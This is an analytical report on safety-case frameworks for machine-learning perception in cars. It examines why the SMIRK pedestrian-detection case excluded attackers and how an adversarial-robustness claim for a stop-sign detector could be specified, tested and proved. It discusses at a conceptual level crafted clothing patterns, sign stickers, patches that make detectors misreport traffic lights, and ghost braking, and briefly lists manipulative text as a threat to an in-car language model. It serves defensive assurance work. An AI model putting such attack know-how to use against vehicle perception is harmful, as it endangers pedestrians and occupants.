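Borg and colleagues chose a deliberately small ODD: a single-lane rural road in clear daytime weather, a top speed of 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. They generated every image in the simulator, using eight human figures and five plain shapes such as cones and cubes. They reserved three of the figures and two of the shapes for the verification data. Engineers who had not worked on the model ran it on these data.

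| Requirement | Detector alone | Detector with safety cage |
|---|---|---|
| Correct detections in at least 93% of images within 80 m | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Misses in at most 7% of images within 50 m | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections in at most 0.1% of images within 80 m | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| At most one miss in five consecutive images, in 99% of sequences within 80 m | 0.13% of sequences fail | 2.3% of sequences fail |

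Borg and colleagues conclude that the component meets all its requirements, but the result in the last row is doubtful. The requirement as written allows 1% of sequences to fail, whereas they apply a limit of 3% in their results. With the safety cage, the component meets the 3% limit but not the 1% limit. This requirement is the most relevant of the four to attacks because it is the only one that limits misses in consecutive images.

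The team then tested the whole system in 25 simulated encounters with a pedestrian. SMIRK braked each time as soon as the predicted collision was less than 4 seconds away, and it avoided a collision in 23 of them. In the other two, the pedestrian started only 15 or 20 metres from the car. SMIRK never braked for a plain shape.

### What robustness covers in SMIRK

Under SMIRK's four robustness requirements, the detector must perform as required in every situation within the ODD and identify pedestrians whatever their upright pose, size or appearance. Read literally, the appearance requirement covers a person whose jacket is printed with a pattern that hides the wearer from the detector.

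The evidence covers much less. "Appearance" in the tests means the clothes, age and sex of the simulator's eight figures, and Borg and colleagues checked the results separately for groups such as men, women, children and running pedestrians. Such breakdowns are good practice because they show weaknesses that an overall average hides. For example, pedestrians at the edge of the image make up only 0.5% of the verification images, but the detector missed 16% of them, and 22% with the safety cage. But a breakdown can reveal a weak group only if someone has defined that group, and nobody had defined one for people wearing crafted patterns.

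The limit on consecutive misses has a similar weakness. The verification data contain 3 × 616 = 1,848 scenarios with a pedestrian. If all were equally long, the detector could miss the pedestrian throughout 18 of them and still meet the 99% requirement.

Borg and colleagues also chose their test cases from a regular grid of speeds, angles and distances, and added random variations of up to 10% in the system tests. They discuss methods that use a network's own gradients to search for inputs that make it fail, which is close to how an attacker works, but they left search techniques to future work. The simulator made it even less likely that they would find such inputs by accident. They point out that simulated scenes contain only what their scripts put there, so the model was exposed to very few objects other than pedestrians. A real road would at least have exposed it to odd posters and clothing.

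The team adapted most of the requirements from a 2020 study by Gauerhof, Hawkins and others on pedestrian detection at crossings, and took the requirement on pose from an example in AMLAS. Reviewers added the requirements on size and appearance at a formal inspection. Even after such a review, an omission in a published example can still pass from one safety case to the next.

### The reason the team gave

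Borg and colleagues mention attacks in three places. In their background section, they write that they do not discuss security because ISO 21448 "explicitly excludes antagonistic attacks". They give security a low priority for the same reason when they rank ten quality characteristics. In their conclusion, they accept that there are good reasons to consider safety and cybersecurity together, and they plan to use SMIRK to study attacks on machine learning.

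Their description of ISO 21448 is right, including for the published version, which they did not yet have. But the standard still covers the model's sensitivity to crafted patterns as a functional insufficiency, so the team could have excluded the attacker and still tested for that sensitivity.

AMLAS gives the exclusion less support. SMIRK brakes on the detector's output, so a requirement to withstand crafted patterns would count as a safety requirement under the test that Hawkins and colleagues set for security requirements. But AMLAS does not oblige a team to propose such a requirement, and SMIRK's vehicle-level requirements came from a process based on ISO 21448. The exclusion is therefore compatible with the "shall" statements in Stages 1 and 2 of AMLAS, and it arose because the vehicle-level requirements were assumed to be correct.

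Omitting adversarial inputs is harder to defend in Stage 6, where the 2021 guidance requires the team to consider erroneous inputs, including those due to adversarial behaviours. Borg and colleagues used version 1.1, so this objection holds only if that version has the same requirement. Their log of erroneous behaviour covers partly hidden pedestrians, children far from the car and the safety cage's poor results at close range, but it doesn't mention adversaries, even to note that someone else is responsible for them.

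The safety argument, which fills an appendix, also omits the exclusion. It includes the assumption about vehicle-level requirements and supports it with a hazard workshop that identified two hazards, a missed pedestrian and "ghost braking", when the car brakes for something that is not a pedestrian. An attacker could cause either. Someone who read only the argument would see both hazards addressed and would not learn that the team had excluded attacks as a cause.

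Leaving out attackers is reasonable for SMIRK because it only runs in a simulator, and the team warns against ever using it in a real vehicle. But they also believe that its requirements would generalise to real systems. A company that copied those requirements would also copy the exclusion, even though people can attack real cars.

The exemption in ISO/IEC TR 5469 for attacks that endanger only the attackers might apply to a person who wears a hiding pattern, since they mainly endanger themselves. It would not cover printed jackets or bags that someone gives to other people, or ghost braking, which endangers the people in the car.

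### What the safety cage would do under attack

The safety argument for SMIRK relies on the safety cage to show that the system monitors erroneous inputs and responds to them acceptably. But if a crafted pattern hid a pedestrian from the system, the cage would probably do nothing or make things worse.

The cage runs only after the detector has found a pedestrian. If a pattern makes the detector miss the person, the image never reaches the autoencoder. If the detector finds the person but the autoencoder flags the pattern as unfamiliar, the cage rejects the detection and SMIRK does not brake. By design, an object rejected once stays rejected, whatever later images contain.

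SMIRK stores a rejection in memory, so an attacker who wants to hide a pedestrian needs to succeed only once. Memory had the opposite effect in the production cars that Wang and colleagues tested, because those cars stored signs.

Even without an attacker, the cage raised the number of missed pedestrians within 50 metres from 165 to 2,927, while greatly reducing false detections. Borg and colleagues accept this because a human is driving, and they argue that the system can leave braking to the driver when it encounters an unfamiliar object. That works for SMIRK, which is level 1 automation, but at level 3 or above the person in the car may not be watching the road.

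The design protects better against ghost braking. SMIRK can brake only when the radar detects something on a collision course, so a poster beside the road would not trigger it. An attacker would need an object in the car's path, such as a box with a picture of a person on it. The cage rejected every plain shape in the tests, but it may well accept a printed person because its network was trained on pedestrians. The team did not test this. The software library that supplied the autoencoder also offers methods for detecting adversarial inputs, but the team used only its outlier detection.

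### The applications that the AMLAS researchers list

In 2025, Paterson and colleagues listed three main published applications of AMLAS: SMIRK, which is the only one from the car industry, and two others on sepsis treatment and wildfire alerts. They welcomed the SMIRK study as independent and impartial evidence and reported its conclusions about the importance of context, safety requirements, simulation and iteration, but did not mention that it excludes attacks.

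SMIRK shows how combining AMLAS with a standard such as ISO 21448, as the AMLAS researchers advise, can go wrong for crafted inputs. Borg and colleagues found the two compatible, but they left attackers out of the SMIRK safety case because attackers are outside the scope of ISO 21448.

The sepsis project's team found the first two stages of AMLAS the hardest, and solved the problem by having clinicians, machine-learning developers and safety engineers define unsafe treatments together. A carmaker could similarly include someone who studies attacks on perception in these stages, before the requirements are fixed. SMIRK's hazard workshop had representatives from every organisation in the project, but they may still have lacked that expertise.

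Paterson and colleagues leave several questions open, including how to define precise metrics for a model's safety requirements and how to monitor whether those requirements and the verification evidence stay valid throughout the model's life. Attackers make this monitoring harder, because a newly published attack can suddenly make old evidence obsolete even though the car and the roads have not changed.

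### Applications from 2025 and 2026

More recent work applies the frameworks to quite different components. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts AMLAS to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards by trial and error. Three other publications use ISO/PAS 8800. The last column of the table is an inference about how an attacker might reach each component and does not come from the publications.

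| Publication | Component | Main subject | Likely form of a crafted input |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* | Vehicle controller | Reaching a goal while avoiding an obstacle and limiting time in unsafe zones | Altered surroundings or sensor data |
| *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* | Battery charge estimator | Dividing the work between ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800 | False measurements from the battery |
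| *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* | Module that detects the geographical limits of the ODD | Deriving AI safety requirements | A false position signal, if the module uses one |
| *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* | Large language model in a car | Value alignment and delay in the model's answers | Text written to manipulate the model |

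A robustness requirement for the stop-sign detector could not be transferred to any of these components. The battery study is the clearest example because it involves no camera and leaves out ISO 21448.

The paper on language models distinguishes upstream assurance, by the company that provides the model, from downstream assurance, by those who build it into a vehicle, and argues that this division changes how safety specialists have to work with model providers. A carmaker that buys a sign detector faces a similar problem. It can test the detector with stickers on signs, but it may need the supplier's cooperation to compute attacks from the model's inner workings or to retrain the model against them.

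A broader proposal shows how a safety argument can seem to cover robustness fully without considering an attacker. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving*, which builds on ISO/PAS 8800, offers statistical methods that it finds largely applicable whatever technology a component uses, though machine learning needs extra care over problems such as over-fitting. The technology matters a great deal for crafted inputs, however, because statistics from ordinary driving do not reveal a detector's weakness to stickers.

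*A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025), which discusses both AMLAS and ISO/PAS 8800, criticises AMLAS for focusing mainly on assurance during development and for not fully explaining how arguments about a model fit into a safety case for the whole system. The first criticism is a little harsh, since Stage 6 of AMLAS covers monitoring in operation. The second applies well to SMIRK, where the vehicle-level process excluded attacks and the argument about the model did not record the exclusion.

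The clearest contrast is the risk assessment by Pavlitska and colleagues, which treats crafted objects and stickers as threats to a car's camera perception. They may have included attacks, unlike the SMIRK team, because two of the three had also worked on patches that fool traffic-light detectors. But they also started from a different process, a TARA, which covers attackers. Their risk assessment is not a safety case and does not show that any particular detector withstands an attack.

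### How far these examples can be generalised

SMIRK is the only complete safety case for camera perception in this very small sample, and a single case cannot show what teams usually do. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026) cites other work on safety cases for driving: one for a small research vehicle controlled by reinforcement learning, one written with a language model for Baidu's Apollo driving system, and a continuously updated argument for level 4 driving. The paper itself covers vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and language into driving actions. Such a model may have no separate sign detector for which a team could set a limit on missed signs.

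Manufacturers' internal work may be quite different. A carmaker has to carry out a cybersecurity risk assessment for type approval, which the SMIRK team did not have to do, and it may have tested its cameras against stickers without publishing the results. It would have good reason to keep them private, since a list of patterns that fool the cameras would help attackers.

Companies are also wary of publishing safety cases. Borg and colleagues report that their industrial partners were very reluctant to put their names to anything that might suggest liability, and that legal discussions can stall a project completely. The researchers had to remove most of the information about which partner had contributed what. Because this was necessary even for a simulated car, public safety cases for real cars are likely to stay rare. The lack of published arguments about attacks is therefore weak evidence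 that manufacturers ignore attacks.

SMIRK's code, trained model and 185 GB of images are public. A researcher could therefore test an attack directly by computing a clothing pattern to fool the exact detector and autoencoder, putting it on a simulated pedestrian and rerunning the 25 braking scenarios.

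## How could a claim of adversarial robustness be written into each framework?

A team could add a claim about crafted inputs to its argument under any of the three frameworks, since nothing in their public text forbids it. AMLAS leaves a branch open for such a claim, and the two ISO documents seem to have room for one. Supporting the claim is harder than writing it, because no number of tests covers every pattern an attacker could print, and the result does not fit a risk target stated in collisions per hour.

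### The claim in full

For the stop-sign detector in the AMLAS example, the claim could read:

> In at least 99% of approaches to a stop sign within the ODD, the detector shall find the sign, in its correct location, in at least 95% of the frames recorded between 80 metres and the sign. This shall hold for every pattern of printed patches that covers no more than 10% of the sign's face, including patterns computed by an attacker who has a complete copy of the detector.

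In symbols, let D(a, δ) be the share of frames in approach a in which the detector finds the sign when pattern δ is on it, and let S be the set of allowed patterns. The claim is

Pr[min D(a, δ) ≥ 0.95] ≥ 0.99,

where the minimum is over every δ in S and the probability is over approaches a. Each choice in it is open to argument.

| Part of the claim | Choice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Property | Sign found in 95% of frames | Same figure as requirement SR1, so the argument above the detector can stay as it is |
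| Allowed changes | Any number of flat printed patches on the face, in any colours, up to 10% of its area | Same as the lower obscuration level in the AMLAS table |
| Attacker's knowledge | Complete copy of the detector | Someone could extract a copy from a scrapped car |
| Viewing distances | 80 metres down to the sign | Same as SR1; about 173 frames at 50 km/h and 30 frames a second, of which the detector may miss 8 |
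| Share of approaches | 99% | An illustrative figure, since no test can show that every approach passes |

The location of the patches matters as much as their area. *Fool the Stoplight* (2025) describes attacks in which a printed patch placed under a traffic light, instead of on it, made detectors report a red light as green. It also reports tests of printed patches with a mobile construction-site light and with fixed lights in a test area. A board mounted below a stop sign would cover 0% of the sign's face, so the claim above would not apply to it. The team would have to add that location to S or state that S excludes it.

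The claim is also only about hiding a sign. False stop signs need a separate claim, tied to SR2.

### Where the claim goes in AMLAS

In AMLAS, the claim becomes a new goal under strategy S2.2, in the branch that the pattern leaves open. It could be numbered G2.6, since the pattern stops at G2.5. Note 7 justifies the goal, because the detector's output determines whether the car stops. The team could instead put the claim under G2.5, the existing robustness goal, but an assessor might then mistake it for another weather requirement.

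From there the verification pattern takes over, in which Hawkins and colleagues have separate goals for test results (G5.3) and formal verification (G5.4). Two details need more care for attacks than for fog:

- **Independence.** For fog, this mostly means hiding the test images from the developers. Attack testers also need something from the developers, namely the finished model, because they compute the patches from it. They can't start until Stage 4 has delivered that model, and they have to start again whenever somebody retrains it.
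- **The test platform.** Goal G5.6 claims that the platform and environment used for testing represent the real ones. A patch that works on a stored image may fail after the car's own camera and image processing have dealt with it, or the reverse. The guidance leaves G5.6 undeveloped, so the team has to write this part of the argument itself.

### Where it goes in the two ISO documents

In ISO/PAS 8800, the claim would be an AI safety requirement under clause 9, traced to a critical scenario in which an attacker alters a sign. Judging by the headings in the contents list of ISO's August 2024 draft, the set S would belong under "Refinement of the input space definition" (9.5.3), and the 95% and 99% under "Metrics, measurements and threshold design" (9.5.5). The text under those headings may require more or less than the titles suggest.

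The same requirement would then appear as a claim in the argument pattern of Annex B. It needs all three kinds of assurance claim point in the draft, the places where the team defends its confidence in a step:

- **Assumption:** why should a reader accept that attackers will keep to 10% of the face? The best answer is probably that larger patches look odd enough for people to report them, which the team could test on drivers.
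- **Inference:** why does finding the sign in 95% of frames mean that the car will stop? This depends on the decision software and the brakes.
- **Evidence:** why should a reader believe that the testers' attacks were strong?

The last of these is the hardest to answer. Annex B is informative, so a company can also leave the question out.

ISO/TS 5083 covers the whole ADS, so in its safety case the robustness claim would support a vehicle-level claim such as "the vehicle stops at stop signs within its ODD". That vehicle-level claim can also draw on a map or on the car's memory of signs. Attacks outside S, such as a bag over the sign, would go with the external assumptions, which the contents list places in clause 7. The public text does not show whether any clause requires a team to do this.

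Each framework needs something different from the cybersecurity team's TARA.

| Framework | Place of the claim | Input from the TARA |
|---|---|---|
| AMLAS | New goal under S2.2 | The threat scenario, before Stage 1, so that the requirements allocated to the detector include tampering; then the attack path, to define S |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | AI safety requirement (clause 9) and claim in the Annex B pattern | The attack path, to decide which altered signs are in the input space; support for the 10% assumption |
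| ISO/TS 5083 | Supporting claim in the ADS safety case | The feasibility rating and the treatment decision; updates after release when someone publishes a new attack |

An ordinary TARA would not contain the 10% figure, because "put a sticker on the sign" is detailed enough for an attack path. The safety team has to ask the cybersecurity team for the size, number and location of the patches, which that team may never have needed to specify before.

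### What 300 trials can show

Suppose testers run 300 approaches on a track, each with a newly computed patch, and the detector finds the sign in at least 95% of the frames every time. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. That chance is 5% when p is 0.0099, so the team can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. The usual approximation for this bound is 3/n after n trials without a failure. A single failure in 300 trials would raise the bound to about 1.6%, and the team would need 473 trials with only one failure to bring it back to 1%.

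The cost is modest. At ten minutes for each approach, 300 take 50 hours of track time.

The trials have to be independent. Two approaches produce 346 frames, but they amount to two trials because the same sticker is in every frame of an approach. Driving past 30 patches ten times each looks like 300 trials, but if the outcome depends mainly on the patch, the effective number is closer to 30 and the bound is 9.5%.

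A more basic limitation is that p is the detector's failure rate under one attack procedure, with its own software, number of search steps and way of choosing among results. Even for that procedure, 1% is not very reassuring, because an attacker with a copy of the detector can run the search 300 times and print only the pattern that works. If each run has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 95%. Testers should therefore also compute many patterns, choose the strongest and count the whole search as one trial.

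If a stronger attack appears, the bound no longer supports the claim. Suppose the testers' method fails 300 times, and a new method published a year later succeeds in half its runs. The old calculation is still correct about the old method, but the claim covers every pattern in S, and the new method has found some that work. More trials of the old method would not have helped, because 3,000 failures would have lowered the bound to 0.1% and the new method would still succeed half the time. This has happened often enough in research, as with the published defences that Ford and colleagues examined, that a team should expect it during the life of a car.

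The safety case should therefore include the attack procedure alongside the 1% figure and list the events that would require a review of the argument, most obviously a newly published attack or a retrained detector.

### What a proof can add

A proof covers every patch of a given kind on an image, so the team can sample approaches instead of attacks. If the team draws 300 approaches at random from the ODD and proves for each that no allowed patch can hide the sign in more than 5% of frames, the 300-trial calculation applies to approaches. It then supports the claim as written for the kind of patch in the proof, and a better search for patches of that kind can't invalidate it.

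The amount of computation is the first obstacle. This estimate assumes that the sign fills 32 by 32 pixels in every frame, which understates the work at close range. A square patch of 10 by 10 pixels covers just under 10% of that area and fits in 529 positions, so one approach of 173 frames needs about 91,500 proofs. At an assumed one second each, these take 25 hours, and 300 approaches take about 318 days on one machine. A carmaker could manage this by using many machines.

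Two smaller patches, each 7 by 7 pixels, can be placed in about 228,000 pairs of positions per frame, which gives over 400 times as many cases as the single larger patch. The claim allows any number of patches because a real attacker can use several, as Eykholt and colleagues did. A proof for one patch supports only a narrower claim, so the team would have to state that limit or find a method that handles many patches at once. Paterson and colleagues warn that formal methods do not scale to many industrial networks even for simpler properties.

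The proof also covers only a mathematical description of the patch. That description can allow every colour inside the square, which deals with most doubts about printing. But a glossy sticker can throw glare onto the paint beside it, and camera blur mixes its colours into pixels outside the square. In AMLAS the team would have to defend the translation into formal properties in justification J5.2, and argue under goal G5.8 that the formal model behaves like the real one. Hawkins and colleagues leave G5.8 undeveloped too.

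A failed proof is also useful, because formal methods typically produce a counter-example. Testers can print that pattern and check on the track whether it matters.

A sensible argument would combine proofs for single patches on a sample of approaches with physical attacks using several patches. The 99% would rest on the proofs, and the team would present the attacks as a search that found no failures.

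### The objection that nobody knows how often attacks happen

Safety engineers have good reason to resist a claim of adversarial robustness, because they can't include it in a total of collision rates without a sound estimate of how often a car meets an altered sign. If they leave it out, they treat attacks as if they never happen, and if they guess the frequency, the guess determines the result.

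The second part of the objection, more awkward for supporters of robustness claims, is that adversarial training can make a detector worse in fog, and engineers can measure how often fog occurs. A team that demands robustness to attack may be accepting a known harm to prevent one it can't quantify.

The reply is to make the claim conditional, so that it covers what happens if an attacker puts a patch on the sign but not how often anyone does. The feasibility rating from the TARA then determines which attackers the claim has to cover. The criterion might be: "For every attack path rated medium or high, the detector shall satisfy the claim for the patterns that the path allows." A heading in ISO's August 2024 draft, "The role of quantitative targets and qualitative arguments" (8.6), suggests that an assurance argument can include such criteria alongside numerical ones.

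This works only if the team rates the attack's difficulty against an undefended detector. Otherwise, it could rate the attack as hard because its detector is robust, and then use that rating to justify skipping the test.

The conditional form also allows a rough estimate of whether adversarial training is worth the extra misses it may cause in fog. Suppose a car has one collision per million hours at stop signs in heavy fog and crashes after 1 in 10 misses. If adversarial training doubles the misses in fog, it adds another collision per million hours. If it also cuts the chance of missing a stickered sign from 90% to 10%, it prevents an average of 0.08 collisions for each stickered sign the car meets. The training then prevents more collisions than it adds if the car meets such a sign more often than once in 80,000 hours.

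Nobody knows the true rate, but people can argue sensibly about that threshold. For a fleet of 100,000 cars that each drive an hour a day, the threshold amounts to 1.25 encounters a day, and one altered sign on a busy road could produce more than that. These figures are invented, but a team could do the same calculation with its own.

Some questions remain open after this reply:

- The feasibility rating for the same sticker can range from very low to high, so two companies could apply the same criterion and only one would have to test.
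- The attacker chooses the sign. If the 1% of approaches that fail are all at a few signs, perhaps ones that face the low sun, an attacker who knows this will go there.
- One pattern can fool every car of a model on the same day. A collision rate averages this away, and a conditional claim doesn't mention it.
- The total risk figure still leaves attacks out, and whoever accepts the safety case has to weigh it against a separate statement in different units.

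*Testing autonomous vehicles and AI* (2024) proposes a security audit for AI components, preceded by an assessment of how likely each threat is to occur. The assessment uses four levels of concreteness, from theoretical research that is independent of driving to a vulnerability that someone has exploited in practice. These levels are a partial substitute for a rate, and an authority could require the claim from a certain level upwards. The fourth level is reached only after a real attack, so the threshold would have to be lower, perhaps at a demonstration on a production car.

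### Proposals for testable requirements

The nearest published precedent is a German paper, *Towards Audit Requirements for AI-Based Systems in Mobility* (Alagarswamy, Berghoff and colleagues, 2023). It proposes 50 requirements that extend existing vehicle standards to neural networks, and tries out three of them. The team came from the car-parts supplier ZF, a testing company and Germany's Federal Office for Information Security.

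Requirement 7 is the one relevant to attacks: "The performance shall be compliant to the allowed worst-case error." It is rated as highly recommended at all four risk levels of ISO 26262. The auditor chooses the performance measure and the worst case, justifies these choices, runs the test and gives a pass or fail.

They applied it to a classifier for 43 types of German traffic sign and required an accuracy above 90%. The classifier scored 79% when the worst case was heavy rain, simulated on 2,580 images, and 21% when it was a digital attack. It failed both times, but another model could pass in the rain and fail under attack. The requirement would let that model's developer choose rain as the worst case, so it can turn into a test of distribution shift even though it mentions a worst case.

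The attack test is also weak because the paper does not justify its perturbation budget of 0.3. If the budget limits the change to each pixel on a scale from 0 to 1, it allows large changes, of more than 75 of the 255 brightness steps. Alagarswamy and colleagues say that physical attacks are the larger threat and more important to test. The stop-sign claim could serve as a version of Requirement 7 in which S is fixed and the auditor cannot replace the attack with rain.

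In the same audit, the system passed Requirement 33, which covers explaining the model's decisions, because heat maps showed that the decisions depended mainly on the centre of the sign. Evidence that a model relies on the right part of the image is evidently a poor guide to how it behaves under attack.

The requirements came from a project whose final results the German BSI published as *AIMobilityAuditPrep* (2022). A follow-up, AIMobilityAudit, was to develop concrete test criteria and recommendations, according to the trade site B2B Cyber Security. These would address the main gap in Requirement 7. Slides from the BSI (2023) place the work within a larger plan for a modular catalogue of requirements and matching audit tools, which the office wants to feed into standards and regulation. The only source on the outcome is a blog post by the consultancy ADVISORI, *Digital attack surfaces in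 the car*, which reports that the project developed a process for deriving and evaluating test criteria and that significant gaps in verifiable requirements remain. A process for deriving criteria does not itself set them, so a carmaker would still have to choose its own patch size and pass mark.

France ran a comparable project, PRISSMA, from 2021 to 2024. It ended with *Tests and Audit Requirements*, a report on audits and tests for AI in autonomous mobility. Régnier, Girard-Satabin and colleagues wrote the report, and the group included staff of a national testing laboratory and several research institutes.

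Other work could supply parts of the evidence. *Defenses against Evasion Attacks in the Eyes of Automotive Industry* derives practical requirements from industry standards and compares 78 published defences against them. This comparison would help a team choose a defence before testing the claim. *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing the Safety and Robustness of Autonomous Driving* (2025) sets out a framework that tests both the perception module and the whole driving system, with attacks and natural distribution shifts as separate scenarios. The stop-sign claim needs results at both levels, since the vehicle may stop correctly even when the detector fails.

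Most proposals to extend one of the three frameworks address topics other than adversarial robustness. One 2025 proposal, for example, adapts AMLAS to reinforcement learning. The 2026 risk assessment by Pavlitska and colleagues is more relevant and includes a safety goal on adversarial manipulation, but a company that adopted this goal would have to specify a patch size, an attacker and a pass mark before anyone could test it.
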